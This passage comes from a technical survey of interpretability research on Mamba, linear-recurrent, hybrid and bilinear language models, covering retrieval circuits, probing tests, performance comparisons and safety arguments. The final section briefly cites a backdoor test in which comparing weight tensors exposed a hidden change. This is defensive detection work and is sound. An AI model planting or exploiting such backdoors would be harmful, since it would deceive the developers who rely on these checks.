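The evidence that this relieves a bottleneck is weaker. An even spread of activity doesn't obviously indicate a narrow channel, and the intervention amplified more than three quarters of the layer. On an instruction-following benchmark, Mohan and colleagues found that steering layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, while steering nearby layers lowered it. This shows only that layer 20 can be steered without lowering accuracy. The paper also reports an average gain for Mamba of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%, which can't both be right if they use the same measure.

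Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model from scratch, and it did better on tests of long texts. But the redesign combined seven changes that they didn't test separately, so it isn't clear which ones helped.

### More than one circuit

A study can find components that matter without finding all of them. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) examines how Mamba responds to text boundaries, such as line breaks and the beginning-of-text marker. Δ tends to be large at these tokens, so the layer writes strongly to its state.

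Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one Δ. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and Zhang selected the heads whose Δ responded specifically to the opening marker, about 5% of all heads. Disabling them greatly increased the model's prediction error just after the marker and reduced its success at finding an item hidden in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 to zero.

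They then chose a second set of heads, those with the highest activation at the marker. The two sets had only 13 of 254 heads in common, yet disabling the second had at least as large an effect as disabling the first. Someone who had found only one set could easily have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

Jiang and Zhang selected the heads by their Δ, but altering Δ changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats (the usual unit of prediction error), whereas suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. One of the alterations removed the part of Δ that depends on the token and left only a learned constant. In these tests, the heads hardly needed the token-dependent decay that makes Mamba's recurrence hard to analyze in advance.

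The results were simpler for Mamba-1, where each channel has its own Δ. In a 130-million-parameter model, disabling the channels that respond to the opening marker raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than disabling random channels. Jiang and Zhang suggest that a Mamba-2 head has to handle several kinds of boundary because its channels share one Δ, and that this spreads the mechanism over overlapping sets of heads.

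### Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that a layer contains information, such as the parity of the text so far, but the model may not use it. Researchers often check whether it does by deleting the direction the probe found and measuring the drop in performance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable because deleting one direction usually leaves the information in place.

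Jiang trained small transformers, Mamba models and other recurrent networks to track parity, permutations of three objects, and the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang then trained a probe, deleted its direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe nearly always did as well as the first. For Mamba on parity, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

Suppose a layer stores the same number in two coordinates and the probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves the number available in the second. If the model also reads the first, its performance collapses despite the remaining copy, whereas if it reads the second, its performance doesn't change even though it needs the number. Researchers therefore can't tell from either result whether the model depends on the number.

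A better test is to keep deleting directions and training new probes until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%.

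The exception was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average, though the loss varied widely between training runs. In one run, no linear probe could recover parity after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. Jiang notes that information can survive in a nonlinear form that these probes miss.

Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained language models. On parity, deleting directions that stored the relevant information removed 89% of a 130-million-parameter Mamba's above-chance accuracy and 71% of a similar transformer's, while deleting random directions removed 1 to 2%. Most of these deletions were incomplete because the larger models stored the information in more directions than the procedure was allowed to remove.

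A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where deleting its direction will most harm the model's performance. When the fine-tuned Mamba tracked brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same deletion at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

Changing part of a model's computation can alter its answer even if the model doesn't need that part to reach the answer. At layer 22 of the fine-tuned Mamba, inserting activations from another run almost completely switched its answer on parity, but deleting any single direction there had no clear effect. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's name-swapping is likewise evidence that the averaged vectors are enough to control the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model has other ways to reach it.

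A component's role can also change with the task. Removing the short convolution from Jiang's small Mamba models lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on permutations and 6.8 on parity, but made no significant difference on brackets.

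## How hybrid models divide retrieval between layer types

Large models with linear-recurrent layers usually keep some softmax attention layers, which can look up details that a recurrent layer's fixed-size memory has lost. Models that mix the two kinds of layer are called hybrids.

Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. It stores keys and values in only eight layers, a quarter as many as a standard transformer of the same depth. Nemotron-H-8B uses softmax attention in only four of its 52 layers. Another 24 use Mamba-2, and the rest process each token separately.

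Michalak and Abreu (2025) concluded in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that hybrid models retrieve only in their softmax attention layers. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked three hybrids to find it. When they switched off all the attention heads, accuracy fell to 0%, and repeating the text and the question in the prompt didn't help. In one model, Jamba-Mini-1.6, about 15% of the heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval.

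The experiment left the recurrent layers running, so it shows that retrieval needs the softmax attention layers but not whether those layers depend on the recurrent ones to retrieve. This result therefore doesn't justify ignoring the recurrent layers when studying retrieval.

### Recurrent layers build the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The intact models answered at least 99% of these questions correctly.

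The researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and read its answer from there. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), a softmax layer that they call the reader. They then ran two tests on each block of three recurrent layers. In the removal test, they set the output of the block's recurrent layers to zero. In the transplant test, they ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the final token from the first run into the second. If the model then answered the first prompt's question in the second run, the block's output had determined which entry the model retrieved.

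| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Transplants that redirected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 100% | 83% | – |
| First block (layers 0–2) | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Block before the reader (layers 16–18) | 100% | 6% | 99% |

No other block redirected the answer, so the block before the reader controls what the model retrieves. The model can still retrieve the right entry without this block, because later softmax layers find it even though the reader no longer does.

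The reader finds an entry by comparing its query with the dictionary's keys, so the block could affect either one. When Zeng and colleagues left the block out of the query computation only, the reader favored the right entry on about half of the prompts. When they left it out of the key computation only, the reader favored the right entry on every prompt. The block therefore acts mainly on the query.

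The information comes from the block's recurrent memory, which already holds the identity of the queried key before the final token. Copying the memory from the other run just before that token redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at that token redirected none.

The first block has a simpler role in this task: it only has to re-encode each token's identity in a form that later layers can use. When the researchers replaced the block with a single linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy stayed at 100%. The block does more in ordinary text, where the same replacement raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.6 to 44.7. The linear map is easy to analyze, but the researchers fitted it to recorded activations rather than deriving it from the weights.

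*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes retrieval in both transformers and state-space models as a two-stage process, in which some heads summarize each segment of the text in one token and later heads retrieve the relevant summary. Zeng and colleagues compare their first block to the summarizing stage and the reader to the retrieving stage, but the query-building block has no counterpart in the earlier account.

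### Moving the block to another model

The query-building block also works in a model from another family. Zeng and colleagues removed this block from a one-billion-parameter Granite model, which uses Mamba-2, and inserted the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses Gated DeltaNet. They left both models' weights unchanged but fitted linear maps between the models' activations. Accuracy was 92% with the inserted block, 1% with nothing inserted in its place, and 28% when they switched off the inserted block's recurrent computation. The two recurrences had apparently learned interchangeable ways to build a query, at least for small dictionaries.

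The circuit is more complicated in larger models. In Qwen3.5 models with up to nine billion parameters, one block guides three readers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, five blocks guide four readers, and redirecting the answer reliably required transplanting all five. Removing all five left accuracy at 100%, so the model has some other way to find the entry. In a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, removing the query-building blocks lowered accuracy to 34%.

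### Retrieval after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions that require two lookups. For example, a model reads that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and is then asked "Where is the ball?" The model must first find "Alice", a name that isn't in the question, and then use it as a key to find "garden".

To follow this key through the model, they copied the vector at the final token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. The model's answer should shift toward Alice's location in the second story if the vector carried the key, but stay with her location in the first if it carried the finished answer. In Nemotron-H-8B, the vector acted most strongly as a key just before layer 40, the last attention layer, and as an answer after it. The four attention layers accounted for 95% of the conversion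 from key to answer in one version of the task. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers before layer 40 partly changed which person the model looked up, so those layers help carry the key to attention.

Five Mamba-2 layers follow layer 40, each with a memory matrix that stores values under keys. Because the layer computes its query separately, the researchers could replace the memory without changing the query. Their test had three steps:

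1. They took a story in which Alice is in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, with a question about Alice's ball.
2. They recorded the memories from two other prompts, both with a question about Carol's cup. One prompt had the same locations as the story, and the other had Alice's and Bob's exchanged.
3. They ran the original story twice, inserting one set of memories each time into the layers after the last attention layer, at the final token.

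The two runs differed only in where the inserted memories placed Alice and Bob. If the late layers look up Alice in their own memory, the exchange should make "kitchen" more likely relative to "garden". This happened in four of the seven hybrids tested:

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Increase in the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" | Increase in how often "kitchen" ranked first without the last attention layer's contribution |
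|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 | 22 points |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 | 11 points |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 | 4.4 points |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 4 | × 1.3 | 1.4 points |

In ordinary runs, the exchange changed the odds but not the top answer, because attention had already put "garden" several logits ahead. A three-logit lead multiplies the odds by about 20, far more than the exchange can overcome. The last column therefore shows the results without the last attention layer's contribution at the final token.

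The layers seem to look up Alice by name. In Nemotron-H-8B, swapping two locations unrelated to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. When the researchers rearranged the facts in the inserted memory, the answer followed Alice's name rather than her old position in the list.

It isn't clear why only some hybrids do this. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no effect, which fits its design, since its memory is a vector with no key-value pairs to look up. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 showed none either, although their late layers have the same kind of memory as those of the four models in the table. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is a reduced version of the 12B model, so neither the architecture nor the training data is enough to explain the difference. The effect also depends on the content, since it disappeared in Nemotron-H-8B when the places were room numbers.

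### One main route and a weaker second one

The two papers agree that, in the main route, recurrent layers carry the information about what to look up and softmax attention looks it up. Kale and colleagues add a second, weaker route, in which late recurrent layers read the answer from their own memory.

The second route is consistent with the results for Qwen3.5. That model's last layer is a softmax layer, so no recurrent layer follows it and this route can't exist there. The Granite models that Zeng and colleagues studied do have recurrent layers after their last softmax layer, but the transplant test counted only changed answers, so it could have missed a small shift in the odds.

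A third experiment seems harder to reconcile with the second route. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models read a text, erased either their attention memory or their recurrent memory, and then asked a question. Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B kept 64 to 98% of their normal retrieval accuracy without the recurrent memory, but retrieved nothing without the attention memory, even from very short lists.

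Neither model has a recurrent layer after its last attention layer, though, because Falcon-H1 runs attention and recurrence side by side in every layer. The result also fits the query-building circuit, because the researchers erased only what the recurrent layers had stored from the text. Those layers could still process the question and build a query from it.

The recurrent memory controlled the language of the answer. When Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention memory of one text with the recurrent memory of another, at least 99% of answers gave the value from the first text in the language requested in the second. With only the attention memory, a model told to answer in French could name French as the requested language but still replied in English.

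These interventions support different conclusions. As in the Mamba studies, removing a part can hide its role if a backup takes over, and the damage can itself distort the result. Transplants and memory swaps do less damage because they insert values from real runs, but they can't show that the model needs the part. The evidence on the second route is that four models can read a binding from late memory, but that attention still determines the answer in ordinary runs.

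### Tracing an answer to its source

An analyst can find out which words led to an answer without identifying the circuit. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces influence back through both softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet's memory. The method compares a run on the original text with a run in which the tokens under study are replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. It then divides the change in the log-probability of a fixed response among those tokens.

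Ordinary derivatives don't add up to a change of this size. Suppose a step multiplies *a* and *b*, which are 2 and 3 in the masked run and 4 and 5 in the original. The product rises from 6 to 20, a change of 14, but the derivatives at the original values give 5 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 18. DeltaTrace instead uses the average of each value across the two runs, so it credits *a* with 4 × 2 = 8 and *b* with 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 14. It applies similar rules to every step, including each memory update, so the tokens' scores add up to the total change. A negative score means the token made the response less likely.

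The total is exact, but how the method divides it is partly a convention. Changing a first would credit a with 6 and b with 8, while changing b first would credit a with 10 and b with 4. DeltaTrace averages the two results. The scores apply only to one text and one choice of masked tokens.

In tests where the relevant passages were known, the method worked at least as well on a hybrid as on a transformer. For questions that require combining facts from several sentences, Liang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring sentences, up to 30% of the text. The selection contained every supporting fact for 96% of questions with the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B and 85% with the transformer Qwen3-8B. The hybrid also scored higher on the ten other tests of this kind. The recurrent memory was clearly no obstacle, but the two models differ in more than their layers, so the results don't show that hybrids are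 easier to trace.

### Fine-tuning changes how hybrids retrieve

The division of work between layer types can change with further training. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen3.5-4B answered questions when it could use information from a text through both kinds of layer or only one. Before fine-tuning, it answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both kinds, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with recurrence alone. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely more on attention. Accuracy rose to 34.6% with both kinds and 25.0% with attention alone, but barely changed with recurrence alone, at 5.0%. Extra training that forced the model to use its recurrent memory improved its overall accuracy further.

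Reasoning training can damage the attention that hybrids depend on. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, studied hybrids made by converting trained transformers, replacing most of their softmax layers with recurrent ones. They fine-tuned these models on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The models got better at mathematics, but several became much worse at finding an item hidden in a long text. These are the scores, in percent, for HypeNet-9B, with texts of about 256,000 tokens in the two retrieval tests:

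| Version of the model | Retrieval test 2 | Retrieval test 3 (harder) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2 | 52.0 | 17.6 |
| After reasoning fine-tuning | 9.4 | 22.8 | 39.8 |
| With the original query and key matrices restored | 19.6 | 42.6 | 37.6 |

Restoring the query and key matrices of the softmax layers recovered part of the lost recall and kept most of the gain in mathematics. In a smaller model, restoring the value matrices instead made recall worse. The recall loss therefore comes at least partly from changes in which positions the softmax layers attend to.

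Zhou and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If each reasoning step depends mainly on the one before, the training signal for an attention score shrinks exponentially with the distance between the two tokens, so training favors nearby tokens. A hybrid has few softmax layers, so damage to them matters more. However, the theorem relies on a simplified model of text that could also describe ordinary writing, yet fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised HypeNet-9B's two retrieval scores to 78.4% and 86.8%. Training on a different set of reasoning examples also raised HypeNet-5B's score on the harder test from 75.2% to 91.4%, so reasoning training isn't always harmful.

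### Easier to locate, harder to explain

Retrieval is easier to locate in a hybrid than in a standard transformer because it involves fewer attention layers. Kale and colleagues found that the conversion from key to answer was spread over the equivalent of 1.7 to 2.0 attention layers in hybrids that alternate layer types, compared with 2.9 to 8.0 in models with attention in every layer. The recurrent memory is also easy to experiment on, because it is a fixed-size matrix that researchers can copy or replace however long the text is.

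Explaining the computation from the weights is harder, because a hybrid has both the softmax of attention layers and the text-dependent transitions of recurrent layers. An analyst also has to understand how the two kinds of layer pass information to each other. The researchers could use the formula for Mamba-2's memory to decide what to swap, but they had to test each hybrid to find out whether it read from that memory. Anyone who fine-tunes one of these models may have to test it again.

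## Performance compared with standard transformers

A design that is easier to analyze may predict text worse, train more slowly or need more data. Most comparisons report the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Others report perplexity, which is e^loss, so a 0.01 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 1%. The size of a gap depends on what the researchers kept equal. For example, a model that needs more data may process it faster, and a model with lower loss on the same amount of data may have more parameters.

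### Bilinear feed-forward layers

Noam Shazeer tested bilinear layers in 2020, three years before Sharkey proposed them for interpretability. At equal parameter counts, transformers with bilinear layers filled in missing stretches of text better than those with ReLU layers and almost as well as those with SwiGLU layers.

Pearce and colleagues measured the difference again with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. ReGLU is a gated layer like SwiGLU that uses a ReLU. These are the final losses:

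| Kept equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had 1.6% higher perplexity than the SwiGLU model, which needed 6% fewer passes to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the gap almost vanished, because the bilinear model has no nonlinear function to compute and so processed more data. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient GPU code could change this. They found the same pattern at the other sizes they tried.

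Training for longer only makes up the difference if there is enough data. Dooms and colleagues trained their house-number classifiers, the χ-nets, with the same settings as ordinary ReLU networks and compared test accuracy:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The χ-net needed four layers to match a two-layer ReLU network. Extra training passes over the same images helped the ReLU networks but sometimes did not help the χ-nets, so more training could widen the gap.

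### Bilinear attention

Riggs's test is also the main evidence on replacing the softmax. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, combining bilinear or SwiGLU feed-forward layers with bilinear or softmax attention, and counted the batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention needed slightly more batches, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more than the standard one.

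Riggs estimates that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better, partly because bilinear attention has extra parameters. Only softmax attention had a specialized GPU program, so Riggs also compared the two by number of batches instead of time, assuming that a step would take equally long if both had such a program.

The training settings are a bigger problem. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. The improvement at 500 million parameters could mean that bilinear attention benefits more from scale, but Riggs suspects the earlier variants did worse because other people had tuned the settings for softmax attention at that size. Riggs also tried differential attention, a published design that reportedly needs about 36% less data than softmax attention. It did about 100% worse, and Riggs couldn't tell whether the cause was the scale, the settings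 or a bug. If the setup can produce an error that large, a 4% difference between single runs is weak evidence.

A scaling study, which trains models of many sizes and fits a curve to their losses, would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one for bilinear transformers. Riggs postponed one to work on interpreting the models, and guessed that only four or five people were working on this approach full time. The bilinear attention model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* is far too small to show whether the design is competitive, with a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

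### Average loss in linear-recurrent models

Researchers have tested linear recurrences far more thoroughly. Early linear attention predicted text worse than softmax attention even on short texts, but newer designs have closed the gap. *Mamba-3* reports a comparison at four sizes, with every model trained in the same way on the same 100 billion tokens. None of the recurrent models has any softmax attention. These are the perplexities on held-out text:

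| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 16.89 | 16.76 | 16.52 | 16.59 | 16.46 |
| 440 million | 13.03 | 13.00 | 13.01 | 12.87 | 12.72 |
| 880 million | 11.42 | 11.35 | 11.37 | 11.23 | 11.11 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.47 | 10.45 | 10.35 | 10.24 |

The MIMO variant of Mamba-3 writes four key-value pairs per token into a memory of the same size, and has narrower feed-forward layers to keep the parameter count equal. Every recurrent model beat the transformer at every size. The transformer's perplexity was 2.4 to 2.8% higher than Mamba-3 MIMO's across sizes, and the gap showed no sign of closing as the models grew.

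Cerruti and colleagues, a group that includes one of DeltaNet's inventors, got a more mixed result. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. The hybrids mostly had one softmax layer in every three. These are the final losses with Muon, the better of the two optimizers they tried (an optimizer is the method that adjusts the weights during training):

| Recurrent layer | Pure model | Hybrid |
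|---|---|---|
| None (softmax attention only) | 2.349 | – |
| DeltaNet | 2.334 | 2.299 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.397 | 2.321 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.290 | 2.273 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.415 | 2.345 |

All the hybrids beat softmax attention, though Gated DeltaNet-2 did so only barely. Of the pure models, two did better and two did worse.

The training method mattered about as much as the architecture. With AdamW, the more common optimizer, the softmax model's loss was 2.413, and switching to Muon lowered it by more than most of the gaps in the table. The best AdamW learning rate for the recurrent designs was also about three times higher than for softmax attention, so comparing all the models at one rate can favor either side. Cerruti and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between single runs.

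Scaling studies also suggest that linear recurrences scale about as well as softmax attention. According to *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that models without softmax attention scaled much like transformers between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that, across three sizes of image model, loss fell with size along nearly the same curve for linear and softmax attention.

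### Recall and long texts

A good average loss can hide poor recall, because most tokens can be predicted without looking up a detail that a fixed-size memory may have lost. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured both in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Their hybrids use sliding-window attention, a softmax attention that covers only the last 2,000 or so tokens. The last two columns are average scores in percent:

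| Model | WikiText perplexity | Common-sense tests | Recall from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.22 | 50.86 | 38.07 |
| Gated DeltaNet, pure | 16.40 | 52.07 | 28.09 |
| Gated DeltaNet, hybrid | 16.00 | 52.25 | 39.11 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO, pure | 16.45 | 52.39 | 28.35 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO, hybrid | 15.81 | 52.72 | 40.11 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, pure | 15.90 | 53.11 | 29.88 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, hybrid | 15.62 | 53.97 | 42.28 |

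The pure models did better than the transformer at everything except recall, where even the best was eight points behind. Most of that gap comes from tests that require finding a specific detail in a document. On one of these, FDA, the transformer scored 54.8% and the pure Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 20.0%. On trivia questions, the pure model was slightly ahead.

The transformer in this comparison may have been weak. Its perplexity was 17% higher than Gated DeltaNet's, whereas the difference in *Mamba-3*'s comparison was only 0.6%. The two papers used different test texts, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the discrepancy.

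*Mamba-3* reports the same weakness in recall. On FDA, its transformer scored 58.4%, while the pure Mamba-3 models scored 23.4% and 29.3%. A hybrid with one softmax layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9%.

The recall scores in the table also overstate how well the hybrids of Hatamizadeh and colleagues retrieve information, because the documents were cut to about 2,000 tokens and the sliding window covered the whole text. The hybrids did much worse on longer texts. In the easiest test, which hides an item in repetitive filler, the Gated DeltaNet-2 hybrid scored 100% at 2,000 tokens, 55% at 4,000 and 27% at 8,000. The window covers about half of a 4,000-token text and a quarter of an 8,000-token one, so these scores are roughly what one would expect if the model found the item only when it was inside the window. The pure version, which has no window, still scored 98% at 8,000 tokens.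 This fits the evidence that softmax layers do most of the retrieval in hybrids.

The transformers in both papers scored 0% on these hidden-item tests when the texts were twice as long as those used in training. *Mamba-3* suggests that rotary embeddings may be the cause. Because the models never saw texts of that length in training, the failure doesn't show a limit on what softmax attention can recall.

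Recall determines how many softmax layers a hybrid needs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models that combine six kinds of linear attention with different shares of softmax layers. Changing the share hardly affected ordinary prediction, but recall improved with more softmax layers, especially beyond one for every three linear layers. The paper recommends three to six linear layers per softmax layer.

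### Hybrids at larger scale

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the designs in much larger models. They work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi Delta Attention. Their hybrid has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every softmax layer and uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. They trained it and a softmax-only model with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they reported scores of 51.0 for the hybrid, 47.9 for a similar hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 47.2 for the softmax-only model.

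They chose the ratio by training smaller models with equal amounts of computation:

| Recurrent layers per softmax layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0 (softmax only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Only the hybrid with the fewest softmax layers did worse than softmax attention alone. As in *Mamba-3* and the Gated DeltaNet-2 paper, though, the new layer's designers ran the comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own design than the baseline.

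Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained three hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters, all with the same few full softmax layers but different recurrent layers. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7% over a range of tests, Kimi Delta Attention 61.3% and Mamba-2 60.1%. The kind of recurrent layer therefore still affects performance when softmax layers can attend to the whole text. The experiment did not include a softmax-only model of this size, so it does not measure the gap to a standard transformer.

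### Speed and memory

The main advantage of linear recurrences is that they use less memory and run faster on long texts. Zhang and colleagues report that their three-to-one hybrid needs up to 75% less storage for keys and values and reaches up to six times as many tokens per second with a million tokens of context.

Training gets faster too, but only on long texts. Cerruti and colleagues timed training steps on 32,000-token texts. A softmax model took 3.37 seconds per step, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid took 1.56, and a pure Gated DeltaNet model took 0.96. At about 4,000 tokens the differences were much smaller, and the models with Kimi Delta Attention, which had the lowest losses, trained more slowly than the softmax model.

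### The cost of removing more nonlinear steps

The recurrent models in these comparisons still contain many steps that are hard to analyze, such as SwiGLU layers, output gates and short convolutions followed by a nonlinear function. Some experiments show how much the models depend on these steps.

In a 440-million-parameter test, *Mamba-3* did slightly better without the short convolution and its nonlinear function, with a perplexity of 15.72 compared with 15.85. Its recurrence partly replaces them, because each update adds a weighted mixture of the current and previous tokens' contributions. Arora and colleagues usually traced the pairing of keys with values to Mamba's convolution. Without the convolution, this pairing could happen inside the recurrence, which could help an analyst.

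These steps mattered slightly more for the smaller models in *Kimi Linear*. Removing the convolution raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, and removing the output gate raised it to 5.67. Pitorro and Treviso likewise found that removing a nonlinear function from Mamba-2 reduced translation quality very little.

These drops in performance are small, but each experiment removed only one or two steps, and the drop from combining the changes may not equal the sum of the separate drops. None of the experiments combined a linear recurrence with bilinear feed-forward layers, so they don't show how well a language model would perform if nearly all its steps were linear or bilinear.

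### Converting existing models

Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues converted the feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, from SwiGLU to bilinear. SwiGLU applies the function

x · sigmoid(βx)

to one of its two projections, usually with β = 1. The sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. At β = 0 the function is therefore just x/2, which makes the layer bilinear.

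Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the resulting bilinear model on another 280 million. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same number of additional tokens without changing β. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher, or about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

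This is about three times the gap measured between small models trained from scratch on equal data. But the conversion used only one GPU, one schedule and about 0.01% as much text as TinyLlama's original training, so a longer run would probably do better. The converted model also kept its softmax attention.

Conversion to a hybrid replaces attention layers instead. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes the choice of layers with a switch m for each one:

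output = m × (softmax attention) + (1 − m) × (linear attention)

The switch is 1 for layers that keep softmax attention and 0 for the rest, and the developer decides in advance how many layers keep it. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight softmax layers in a 32-layer model. The choice may matter a great deal if retrieval depends on particular layers, as it did in Qwen3.5-9B. Some of the converted hybrids that Zhou and colleagues studied lost much of their recall when later trained on reasoning, so a good score just after conversion may not last.

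### Which large models use these designs

Linear-recurrent layers are now common in large models, nearly always alongside some softmax attention. *Mamba-3* lists NVIDIA, Moonshot AI and Tencent among the developers that use them, and predicts that because linear layers have weaker recall, they will mostly appear in hybrids.

The largest example is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports 69 of these layers and 24 softmax layers, almost the same three-to-one ratio as in *Kimi Linear* and Qwen3.5. K3 shows that a hybrid can come close to the best models available. At its release, it ranked third on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

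Moonshot AI has since moved further from standard attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24, where a learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to. Raschka also describes GLM-5.3-Flash, which likewise combines Kimi Delta Attention with other attention layers.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, used seven linear-attention layers for every softmax layer in its M1 model, but returned to softmax attention in every layer for M2 in October 2025. The company said that its hybrid models had matched softmax models on standard benchmarks but were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Matched comparisons at small scale could easily miss such a weakness.

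Bilinear models have no record comparable to that of linear recurrences. Developers adopted linear recurrences to save time and memory on long texts, and any benefit for interpretability was incidental. Bilinear feed-forward layers save almost no time or memory, and at best they match SwiGLU at equal training time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* states that tensor theory contributes description rather than efficiency to interpretability. Bilinear attention could in principle save as much on long texts as other linear attention, because it can also run as a recurrence, but Riggs did not test this. Kimi K3 has about 5,600 times as many parameters as the bilinear transformers that Riggs trained, so it is unknown how well bilinear designs would perform at that scale.

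## Arguments about using these designs for safety

Most arguments for adopting these designs for safety concern bilinear models. Advocates have proposed using them to replace frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), to build small, verified models for single tasks, and to learn lessons that also apply to ordinary models. Riggs discussed all three uses in two posts in 2026 and did not consider replacing frontier models the most important.

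### Replacing frontier models

If a frontier model were bilinear throughout, its developer could calculate some of its properties from the weights instead of relying on sample inputs. In the backdoor test, for example, comparing tensors revealed a change that was barely detectable with clean images. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* describes growing support for such architectures as a foundation for trustworthy machine learning.

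However, developers would have to give something up now for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated in a large language model. The same researchers acknowledge that nobody has an incentive to adopt these models at scale if they perform worse than standard ones. Riggs likewise doubts that anyone would deploy a bilinear frontier model if the design scaled, say, 50% worse.

They reply that the performance gap may be small. Riggs estimates that bilinear transformers are at least 90% as efficient as standard ones, but this figure covers only the change of architecture. Riggs expects that training a bilinear model to be easy to interpret would reduce its performance further, and nobody has measured by how much.

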